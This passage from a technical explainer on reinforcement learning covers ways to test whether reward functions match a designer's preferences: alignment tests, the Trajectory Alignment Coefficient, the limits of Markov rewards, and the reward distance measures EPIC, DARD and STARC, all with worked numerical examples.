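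With more features, the lines become planes, but the principle is the same. Brown and colleagues prove that the right set of comparisons encloses a region in which every reward function leads only to policies that are also optimal for the human. An agent whose answers all match the human's must have weights in that region, so the tester doesn't need to watch it act. The inequalities have to be strict to exclude a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, so an agent with that reward might do anything.

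Many comparisons are redundant. In one gridworld, an agent has to reach a green cell worth 50 points and loses 1 point on each white cell and 50 on each blue cell. Two comparisons are enough to test an agent here. One checks that it would rather reach the green cell than visit more white cells, and the other that it would rather cross white cells than blue ones. Tests made of such comparisons classified every agent correctly across a range of random gridworlds.

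Brown and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated driving task in which the tester could not write down the human's reward function and had to infer it from preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six questions, chosen from 100 that the simulated human had answered. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test judged 72% of the reward functions correctly. That is not accurate enough for a safety test, though we can't tell from a pilot how much better a larger study would do.

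The proof also fails if the tester can only watch the agent's actions. Brown and colleagues show that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a policy that acts at random may happen to choose well every time. If half the available actions are right, such a policy passes a ten-action test about once in a thousand attempts. They also prove that two questions can establish approximate alignment in infinitely many environments that share the same states and human reward function, but the tester must be able to build any test environment and see the agent's entire optimal policy in it.

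For a hand-written reward function, the tester knows the weights and can calculate which trajectory it prefers. Finding weights that match the designer's preferences is harder. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the same geometry to find them. They make up pairs of trajectories, each described only by its feature totals, and ask a person which is better. They choose each pair so that the answer cuts the remaining region of possible weights roughly in half. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will accept.

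The method treats every answer as certain, so a mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right weights. Later answers will not contradict the mistake, because each new question concerns only the remaining region. Like the test by Brown and colleagues, the method also depends on the list of features. If passenger comfort matters but is not on the list, no weights for the other features can fully make up for the omission.

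### Degrees of misalignment

Knox and MacGlashan (2024) describe ways to find misalignment and its common causes. Knox's lecture groups the causes under shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting. Muslimani and colleagues build on this work but object that it detects misalignment without measuring how much there is. They make a similar objection to Brown and colleagues, whose definition covers only optimal policies and so leaves out those an agent follows while it is still learning.

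A yes-or-no answer also does little to help a designer choose between imperfect reward functions. The CARLA reward ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked, while the example with returns of 10, 0 and −50 only allows too much risk, but both count as misaligned. The answer can also stay the same when a reward function improves. If the designer changes the crash return in the example from −50 to −500, the indifference point rises from 5/6 to 50/51. Staying parked now beats a drive with a 10% chance of crashing, as it should, but a drive with a 1% chance still has an expected return of 4.9 and beats staying parked. The reward function is much better but still fails, whereas a graded score based on both comparisons would rise.

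## The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues propose a graded score of this kind, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It measures how closely the way a reward function and discount factor rank trajectories matches a person's preferences. If there are no ties, a score of 1 means the two rankings agree on every pair the person compared, and −1 means they disagree on every pair.

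### From preferences to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or of trajectory distributions, and says which is better or that both are equally good.
2. The tester works out the two expected returns for each of those pairs and notes which is higher, or that they are equal.
3. The tester counts four kinds of pair. P is the number of concordant pairs, where the preferred item has the higher return. Q is the number of discordant pairs, where it has the lower return. X₀ counts pairs with equal returns although the person has a preference, and Y₀ counts pairs with different returns although the person calls them equal.
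4. The tester puts the counts into the formula for Kendall's tau-b, the measure Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of reward functions:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with the driving example, in which a completed trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. They add the risky drive, which crashes on one trip in ten and has an expected return of 4. They expect a person to rank the completed trip first, followed by the parked car, the risky drive and the crash.

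| Pair | Person prefers | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trip, parked car | Completed trip | 10 and 0 | Concordant |
| Completed trip, risky drive | Completed trip | 10 and 4 | Concordant |
| Completed trip, crash | Completed trip | 10 and −50 | Concordant |
| Parked car, risky drive | Parked car | 0 and 4 | Discordant |
| Parked car, crash | Parked car | 0 and −50 | Concordant |
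| Risky drive, crash | Risky drive | 4 and −50 | Concordant |

Five pairs are concordant, one is discordant and there are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6) = 0.67.

A larger crash penalty would correct the one mistake. If the crash has a return of c, the risky drive has an expected return of 9 + 0.1c, which is negative only when c is below −90. If c is −91, all six pairs are concordant and the score is 1. If c is −90, the risky drive ties with the parked car and the score is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

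The score changes in jumps. It is 0.67 for every crash return between −90 and 0, so a designer who changes the return from −10 to −80 sees no improvement. A longer list gives a finer scale. If the person also ranks a drive with a 1% chance of crashing, and places it below the parked car but above the riskier drive, there are ten pairs to compare. A crash return of −50 then scores 0.6 because it puts both drives above the parked car, while −500 scores 0.8 because it puts only the safer drive above it. The crash return must be below −990 to score 1.

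The score therefore depends on the list as well as on the reward function. With a crash return of −50, the same reward function scores 1 on the three single trajectories, 0.67 when the list includes one risky drive and 0.6 when it includes two. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of pairs.

Every discordant pair also lowers the score by the same amount, however strongly the person prefers one trajectory to the other. Reversing the person's ranking of two nearly equal drives lowers it as much as reversing their ranking of a crash and a parked car, although Knox and colleagues would consider only the second flaw severe. A designer has to look at the discordant pairs to tell these flaws apart.

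Without ties, the formula becomes much simpler. X₀ and Y₀ are zero, so the score is (P − Q)/N, where N is the number of pairs. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use this form in one of their proofs. If a is the share of concordant pairs, then P = aN and Q = (1 − a)N, which gives

TAC = 2a − 1

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives the same relation for Kendall's tau in research on machine translation. A score of 0.67 thus means agreement on 83% of pairs, and 0.8 means 90%.

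### What ties do

Many reward functions produce ties. For example, a sparse reward function may give 1 point for completing the task and nothing otherwise, so all failures have the same return. In the driving example, such a function gives the completed trip 1, the risky drive 0.9, and both the parked car and the crash 0. Four pairs are concordant, one is discordant, and one is tied only in the returns, so the score is 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. The score would be 0.67 if the function ranked the crash just below the parked car, and 0.33 if it ranked the crash just above. In this example, a tie lowers the score a little more than a third as much as a mistake does.

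Ties in the person's answers also lower the score, unless the returns are exactly equal too. If a reward function gives different returns to the two trajectories in every pair the person calls equal, but gets all the other pairs right, its score is √(P/(P + Y₀)), which is below 1.

A pair that is tied in both rankings appears in none of the four counts. The documentation for *kendalltau*, a function in the SciPy software library, states this rule. A reward function that gives equal returns to two trajectories the person considers equally good therefore avoids the penalty for separating them but gets no direct credit.

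*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) objects to this rule. The paper studies programs that score translations, but its numerical example works equally well for reward functions. Suppose a person judges six runs, of which four are equally bad failures, one is a success and one is a better success. Of the 15 pairs, six are ties. Reward function A gives all the failures the same return but ranks the two successes in the wrong order. Reward function B ranks the successes correctly but gives each failure a different return.

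| | Pairs right, counting ties | P | Q | Y₀ | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function A | 14 of 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Reward function B | 9 of 15 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0.77 |

Tau-b hardly distinguishes A from B. Deutsch and colleagues propose using the share of pairs ranked correctly, including correct ties, which gives 0.93 for A and 0.60 for B. This makes sense for translations, since a program that scores them should give equal scores to two that are equally good. It is less convincing for reward functions, because an agent trained on A would aim for the worse of the two successes, while the mistakes in B affect only the order of the failures. Neither measure accounts for where in the ranking a mistake occurs.

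Tau-b gives no score when a reward function assigns the same return to every item on the list, for example because it gives a reward of 0 at every step. No pair is then concordant or discordant, so P and Q are zero. Y₀ is also zero, because it counts only pairs with different returns. The formula becomes 0/√(X₀ × 0), or zero over zero. Any ties the person states don't change this, because those pairs are tied on both sides and drop out. A useful reward function can have the same problem on an unsuitable list, as the sparse reward function above does on a list of certain failures.

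Leaving out undefined scores can distort an average. Deutsch and colleagues describe translation contests that calculated tau-b separately for many small groups of translations and averaged only the defined results. When they rounded one program's scores to a few values, more of the difficult cases became ties, whole groups dropped out, and the program's average tau-b rose sharply. The same could happen to a designer who averages the TAC over several groups of trajectories, so it is safer to report how many groups had no score.

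### Partial rankings and pairs of reward functions

A complete ranking of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 66 for 12 items, but the TAC doesn't need them all. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with three distributions, in which the person only ranks the first and second above the third. The reward function also ranks the first above the third, but it ranks the second below the third. One pair is concordant and one discordant, so the score is 0. The reward function's ranking of the first against the second doesn't affect the score, because the person didn't compare them.

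Calling a pair a tie lowers the score unless the two returns match exactly, which is rare when returns are sums of many decimals. Leaving the pair out does not affect the score, so a person who cannot decide between two trajectories should skip the pair instead of calling them equal. SciPy's function takes two complete rankings, so a tester with a partial ranking has to count the pairs separately.

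Testers also need to decide whether to count preferences that the person implied but did not state. Suppose the person prefers A to B and B to C, and the reward function ranks B first, then A, then C. The score is 0 on the two stated pairs. If the tester adds the implied preference for A over C, the score rises to 0.33.

Adding implied pairs makes sense only if the person's preferences are not circular, as Muslimani and colleagues assume. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward function can match at most two of the three answers, so the highest possible score is 0.33. A low score can therefore result from inconsistent answers rather than a poor reward function.

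A second reward function can take the place of the person. The tester ranks the same pairs by expected return under each function and compares the results. Two discount factors can be compared in the same way. On the board with the door, the three single trajectories and the policy of trying the door first form six pairs. Changing γ from 1 to 0.8 reverses only one of them, the policy against going round, so the score between the two orderings is 0.67.

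*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the TAC in this way to test R4, a method that learns reward functions. The paper compares the learned functions with the reward functions built into three simulated tasks, using trajectories that agents produced during training. R4 scored highest of five methods for walking (0.72, with the next best at 0.65) and for making a humanoid stand (0.63, with the next best at 0.35). For running, R4 scored 0.60 and a method called PEBBLE scored 0.88. The lowest score was −0.01, which means the learned function ranked trajectories no better than chance.

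### Why shaping leaves the score unchanged

Two reward functions that induce the same ordering should get the same score. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this holds for potential-based shaping when runs go on forever. Suppose a trajectory passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, and the return discounts these additions like any other reward. In total, the return changes by

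(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Each bracket adds a term that the next bracket subtracts, so the sum collapses like a folding telescope. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues. The shaped return of an endless run is therefore

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

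The expected return of a trajectory distribution falls by the average potential of its starting states. If two distributions start in each state with the same probabilities, both expected returns fall by the same amount, so they keep the same order or remain tied. The four counts and the score therefore stay the same.

Shaping can reverse the order of two distributions if their start-state distributions differ. Suppose distribution A starts in state x with probability 3/4, distribution B starts there with probability 1/4, and both otherwise start in state y. Their expected returns are 10 and 8. If the potential is 5 at x and 0 at y, shaping lowers A's expected return from 10 to 6.25 and B's from 8 to 6.75, so B moves ahead.

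Muslimani and colleagues prove that some potential will do this for any two distributions with different start-state distributions. They assign the same potential to every state where A is more likely to start than B, and zero to all others. This potential must exceed the difference in expected return divided by the difference in the probability of starting in those states. Here that bound is 2/(0.75 − 0.25) = 4, so a potential of 5 is enough.

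For this reason, they took all their Hungry-Thirsty test trajectories from runs with the same starting cell and the same food and water positions. A designer whose task has many starting points can compare only trajectories that share a start, or compare policies that all face the same mixture of starts.

### Runs that stop early

The proof covers only endless runs. If a run is cut off after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on the state where the run stops. Suppose two runs start in the same state, which has a potential of 0, and stop after ten steps with returns of 5 and 4. The first stops in a state with a potential of 0 and the second in a state with a potential of 4. With γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 5 and 4 + 0.9¹⁰ × 4 ≈ 5.39, so the order reverses even though both runs start in the same state. If the second run had continued, the shaping terms for the later steps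 would have cancelled the extra 1.39.

Hungry-Thirsty runs stop after 200 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Muslimani and colleagues used for training, the final potential still counts for 13% of its value, so their theorem does not strictly apply to their test task. This probably did not affect their results, because they tested human-written reward functions and rescaled and shifted versions of them, without adding potentials.

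The rule that the potential must be zero wherever a task can end removes this problem for runs that finish. It doesn't help when a time limit can stop a run in any state, because the potential would then have to be zero in every state, which would remove the shaping. But a tester who knows the potential can subtract γᵀΦ(s_T) from each return, or score the reward function as it was before shaping.

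Rescaling raises a similar question. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number α and adds a constant β. In an endless run, the new return is

G′ = αG + β/(1 − γ)

The added amount is the same for every trajectory, so the ordering and the score don't change. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves them when trajectories end, but adding a constant can change them, because it is added more times in longer trajectories. On the board with the door, adding 2 to the reward for each move changes it from −1 to +1. With γ = 1, the returns of the three trajectories change from −2, −4 and −7 to 2, 4 and 7. If the person prefers shorter trajectories, the score on these three falls from 1 to −1. In Hungry-Thirsty, adding a constant doesn't affect the ordering or the score, because all trajectories have the same length.

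### What a full ordering fixes

A reward function that agrees with the designer on every possible pair gets a perfect score on any list of pairs. What we can conclude from this agreement depends on whether the pairs include gambles.

If all the pairs compare certain outcomes, the reward function may still allow far too much risk, as in the driving example. The three single trajectories have the same order whether the crash return is −1 or −5,000. But with a crash return of −1, an agent would set out even if it expected to crash on nine trips in ten, while with −5,000 it would set out only if it expected to crash on fewer than about one trip in 500. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a similar case, in which two reward functions give the same preferences between single steps but have different best actions.

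In some environments, people can find more faults by comparing single trajectories. If a run can contain several trips, a person can compare a parked car with nine completed trips followed by a crash. With γ = 1 and a crash return of −50, the long run has a return of 90 − 50 = 40, so anyone who would rather leave the car parked has found a fault without considering a gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove that the information in such comparisons varies between environments. In some, comparing all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps, determines the rewards of all possible steps up to a common scale. In others, it determines little more than the order of the steps' rewards and which rewards are zero.

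Comparisons between all distributions fix much more. Take the completed trip and the crash as reference points, with returns of 10 and −50. The designer's indifference point then fixes the return of the parked car. If it is 5/6, that return must be −50 + 5/6 × 60 = 0. The same method places every other trajectory on the scale, using a gamble that includes it when it lies outside the two reference points. The only free choices are the two reference returns, which set the zero point and the unit, as on a temperature scale. Two reward functions that agree on all distributions must therefore have returns related by

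G′ = αG + β, with α positive

This is a classical result of utility theory. Skalse and colleagues show that the two reward functions can then differ only by a positive scale factor, by potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and in the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach. The first two are the changes that leave the TAC the same in endless runs with a common start.

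A finite list only narrows the range of possible reward functions. In the four-item example, if the other two returns are 10 and 0, a score of 1 means that the crash return is below −90, but it could be −91 or −5,000. At −91, a drive with a 9% chance of crashing still has an expected return of 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 91 = 0.91, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. A designer who wants to exclude that drive has to put it, or a safer one, on the list.

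People's inconsistency could in theory take the place of gambles. One common model assumes that people make more mistakes when two returns are close, and that the probability of preferring A to B is

exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B)))

Under this model, someone who chooses A 73% of the time reveals a difference in return of about 1, and someone who chooses it 88% of the time reveals a difference of about 2. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy answers can therefore carry more information than perfect ones. But extracting this information requires repeating each comparison many times and depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The TAC does not use it, because the TAC is calculated only from the direction of each preference.

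### Intentions that no reward function can express

Even the best possible reward function may score below 1, because some preferences do not fit any sum of rewards for single steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for reward functions that depend only on the current step. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it never changes direction. If the state is just the agent's position, no reward function makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

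Their proof uses a smaller case with two states and two actions. For example, a robot might inspect two corridors between its base and a far room. The designer wants it to go out along one and return along the other, in either order. Going both ways along the same corridor is bad because the other goes unchecked. The state records only whether the robot is at the base or in the far room.

Let L and R be the rewards for going out along the left and the right corridor, and let l and r be the discounted rewards for returning along them. The four possible runs have these returns:

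| Out | Back | Designer's view | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Good | L + r |
| Right | Left | Good | R + l |
| Left | Left | Bad | L + l |
| Right | Right | Bad | R + r |

The two good returns add up to L + R + l + r, and so do the two bad ones, so the good runs cannot both beat both bad runs, whatever numbers the designer chooses. If left-right beats left-left, then r is greater than l, so right-right beats right-left. If left-right beats right-right, then L is greater than R, so left-left beats right-left. Each concordant pair therefore comes with a discordant one, and every reward function scores 0 on the four comparisons between a good run and a bad one, or 0/0 if all four returns are equal.

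Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition, which concerns time. It says that adding the same first step before two futures may weaken the preference between them but must not reverse it. Here the preference does reverse, because returning by the right corridor is better after going out by the left and worse after going out by the right.

The designer can solve this by recording in the state which corridor the agent took on the way out, so that the reward function can give 1 point for returning by the other one. In principle, this kind of solution always works if the preferences meet the four classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which can be too much for an agent to remember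 or a designer to specify.

Extra memory does not help with preferences that break the classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a fixed limit can break them. Suppose a taxi company accepts at most one crash per 1,000 days and otherwise wants the fastest service. A slow service crashes on 0.5 days per 1,000 and a fast one on 1.5, so the company prefers the slow one. If a coin toss keeps either service off the road on half of all days, the rates fall to 0.25 and 0.75. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the fast one. Mixing each service with the same alternative, staying off the road, has reversed the preference, which the third condition forbids. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines multi-objective goals, risk-sensitive goals, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent would be able to do.

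It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were impossible to express. But real intentions are not random, and the share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike, so this problem may arise less often in tasks with one clear way to succeed.

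A designer with a low score can check whether a better one is possible. Each preference between two trajectories gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, like those Brown and colleagues used for weights. Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to find rewards that make the smallest gap between preferred and rejected trajectories as large as possible. If that gap is positive, the resulting reward function matches every strict preference. If it is zero, no such function exists for that description of the state, and the designer has to enlarge the description or reconsider the preferences.

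## Measuring distance from a known true reward

A tester who knows the true reward can use a program to compare it with another reward function one transition at a time, without anyone ranking trajectories. A transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. Researchers mostly make this comparison to evaluate reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from demonstrations or preferences. The inferred function is often a neural network, which nobody can check by reading it.

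The distance must be zero when a reward function differs from the true reward only in ways that preserve the ranking of policies, such as rescaling or potential-based shaping, and positive otherwise. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

### A shaped copy at distance zero

Suppose a delivery robot ends each step either at a depot or at a shop. The true reward gives 4 for a trip from the depot to the shop and 0 for anything else, and γ is 0.5. One designer adds shaping with a potential of 0 at the depot and −4 at the shop, because a robot at the shop has to go back before it can deliver again. Another designer mistakenly gives 4 for every step that ends at the shop, so the robot earns the most by staying there.

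EPIC first puts each reward function into a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all shaped copies:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm

M(s) is the average reward for a step from state s, with the action and the next state drawn at random from fixed distributions, and m is the average of M over all states. Shaping lowers the reward for every step from s by Φ(s), so it lowers M(s) by the same amount, and subtracting M(s) cancels the change. The term γM(s′) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and γm cancels the constants left over.

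With both places equally likely, the true reward has M = 2 at the depot, M = 0 at the shop and m = 1. The canonical reward for a delivery is 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The shaped copy has M = 1 at the depot, M = 3 at the shop and m = 2, so its canonical reward is also 2 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

| Step | True | Shaped | Faulty | True, canonical | Shaped, canonical | Faulty, canonical |
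|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Depot to shop | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Stay at shop | 0 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ (rho) between two canonical columns. This is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely one column follows the other along a straight line, whatever their scales. The correlation becomes a distance:

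D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent reward functions are at distance 0, opposite ones at 1 and unrelated ones at about 0.71. The shaped copy has a correlation of 1 with the true reward, so its distance is 0. The faulty reward has a correlation of 0.45 and a distance of 0.53. Without the canonical form, the shaped copy would be at 0.71, because its raw values have no correlation with those of the true reward. The faulty reward would be at 0.46 and would wrongly appear closer to the true reward.

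The example counts all four steps equally. In a larger task, the tester has to choose a coverage distribution, which sets how often each transition enters the correlation. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that broadly covers all plausible transitions.

Because EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, it can detect differences between reward functions that would matter only if the environment changed. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a small gridworld with a cliff, and the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both have the same best policy, so training it would show no difference. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile.

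### How much a small EPIC distance guarantees

Regret is the true return an agent loses by following some policy instead of the best one. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret of a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward function:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards, D is the EPIC distance, and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the agents do. If the best policy under either reward function makes some transition with probability p at some time step, the coverage distribution must give that transition a probability of at least p/K. The theorem applies to any environment with the same states and actions where the coverage distribution meets this requirement. It assumes a finite number of states and actions and a discount factor below 1, but a similar result holds for continuous tasks if the rewards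 vary smoothly.

The limit can be very loose. From the depot, a robot that shuttles back and forth earns 4 on every second step, for a return of 5.33. A robot that follows the faulty reward delivers once and stays at the shop, for a true return of 4, so its regret is 1.33. In this example, K is 4 and the root mean square of the true rewards is 2, so the theorem only guarantees that the regret is at most 135. Guaranteeing a regret of less than a tenth of the best return would require a distance below about 0.002.

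In practice, smaller distances can still go with better agents. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by regression on labelled rewards, from preferences between trajectories, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. They then trained agents on each reward function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does.

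| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
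| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and −6.6. EPIC separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones under all three coverage distributions, and the separation held in the altered maze. The test included only four learned rewards, in two clear groups, so it can't show whether EPIC would rank similar rewards correctly.

How Mirage scores depends heavily on coverage. It looks almost perfect on expert moves because an expert never goes near the false goal, but an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as the worst in the table. Only the mixture of expert and random moves visited the false goal often enough to expose the fault, since the expert moves got the agent around the wall and the random moves then carried it off course.

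### Transitions that never happen

EPIC calculates the averages in its canonical form by pairing states with next states at random, including pairs that no agent could experience. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function was trained on nothing like this, so the reward it gives such a step is arbitrary, but that reward still affects the distance.

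Suppose the depot is too busy for the delivery robot to wait there, so every step from the depot leads to the shop. A reward function that gives 4 for waiting at the depot, and otherwise matches the true reward, then gives every possible run the correct return. But its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.85 if all four steps count equally. Removing the waiting step from the coverage distribution lowers the distance only to 0.71, the same as for an unrelated reward function. The distance stays high because the averages in the canonical form still include that step.

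Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which takes these averages over states that the agent could actually reach next. It still removes shaping, and it uses the same Pearson distance. They tested it in Bouncing Balls, a simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, with these results for random moves:

| Reward function | EPIC | DARD | True return of trained agent |
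|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on possible steps, noise on impossible ones | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Learned by regression, impossible steps included in training | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

Agents trained on the unshaped true reward scored 9.6. Three of the four reward functions look almost unrelated to the true reward when measured by EPIC, although agents trained on them did well. When the regression included impossible steps, the EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014, which is strong evidence that those steps caused the problem.

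In a second task, where a robot arm reaches for a target, EPIC placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression-based one (0.165 against 0.182). But agents trained on the preference-based reward scored 33, while those trained on the regression-based one scored 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, though the difference was too small to suggest such a large gap in return.

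DARD needs a model that predicts where each action leads. A model learned from data worked almost as well as the real one in Bouncing Balls, but errors in such a model can make different reward functions look alike. DARD also assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment, so it offers less protection than EPIC against changes such as the ground becoming slippery. Wulfe and colleagues also found that when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, the values left after DARD subtracts the local averages can be mostly noise. This can happen when a robot takes short time steps and its reward is based on its distance from a goal.

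### Bounding regret from above and below

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a whole family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison, for an environment with fixed rules. The calculation has three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward function with a standard version shared by all reward functions that differ from it only by shaping or by how they divide a step's average reward among its possible outcomes.
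2. Normalise: divide the result by its overall size, so that multiplying every reward by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Measure: calculate the distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The tester fixes any policy, such as choosing actions at random, and calculates V(s), its expected return from each state. The canonical reward is then the average, over the next states S′ that can follow, of

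R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)

On the board with the locked door, the rewards of −11 and +9 for pushing the door average to −1. VAL therefore treats that reward function as equivalent to the true one, while EPIC distinguishes between them.

For the delivery robot, VAL with random moves gives the canonical columns in the first table. The true column has length 2.24 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the faulty one has length 4. After both are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is 1.05, twice the EPIC distance. If waiting at the depot is impossible, VAL never uses the reward for it, so the reward function that differed only there is at distance 0. In general, a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions order all policies the same way.

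Skalse and colleagues ask for two guarantees. A distance is sound if a small value rules out a large loss. Let J₁ be the expected true return of a policy and J₂ its expected return under the other reward function. If the other reward function rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ must satisfy

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

Here d is the distance, the bracket is the gap between the highest and lowest true returns a policy can achieve, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the reward functions. The condition covers every pair of policies, including those an agent passes through while learning.

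The delivery robot shows why this is stricter than comparing the two best policies. Shuttling has a return of 5.33 under both the true and the faulty reward. If the robot instead leaves the depot with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays at the shop for good, its return is also 5.33 under the faulty reward but only 2.67 under the true one. An agent guided by the faulty reward has no reason to prefer shuttling to this policy, so it could lose half of the achievable range, whereas the best policy under the faulty reward loses only a quarter.

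A distance is complete if a large value always means that a large loss is possible. The other reward function must rank some policy at least as high as one that earns at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d more true reward, where d is the distance and L is a positive constant. Without this property, a distance could be large even for a harmless reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, though, so a distance of 0.3 in one task can't be compared with 0.3 in another.

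They also prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its regret bound is relative to the size of the rewards, and a large potential can make the rewards very large without changing how much any policy can gain or lose. The busy depot shows that EPIC is not complete, because EPIC reports a large distance where no regret is possible. DARD isn't complete in every environment either. For a step that stays at the shop, DARD can draw the depot as both next states, so it still uses the reward for waiting there. Nobody had proved an upper bound on regret for DARD.

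The comparison is a little unfair to EPIC, which was designed for environments that may change. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If an agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, all policies may earn the same reward, in which case regret is zero however different the reward functions are. STARC has a lower bound because it assumes a fixed environment.

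In their main experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance based on VAL. Regret was measured in the same environments that DARD and STARC used to calculate their distances, so EPIC's robustness to changes in the environment did not help it. Changing how size and distance were measured raised the correlation for VAL to 0.873 in one case, and lowered it for the EPIC canonical form to 0.052 in another.

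In large tasks, a tester has to estimate these distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, so the estimates can rank candidates, but a tester who looked only at the 0.90 would reject a reward function equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues suspect that sampling noise always pushes the estimate up. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, also found that estimated STARC distances failed to identify shaped copies.

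### When the data are thin

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies what happens when the tester knows the rewards of only some transitions, for example from a log of past behaviour. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions.

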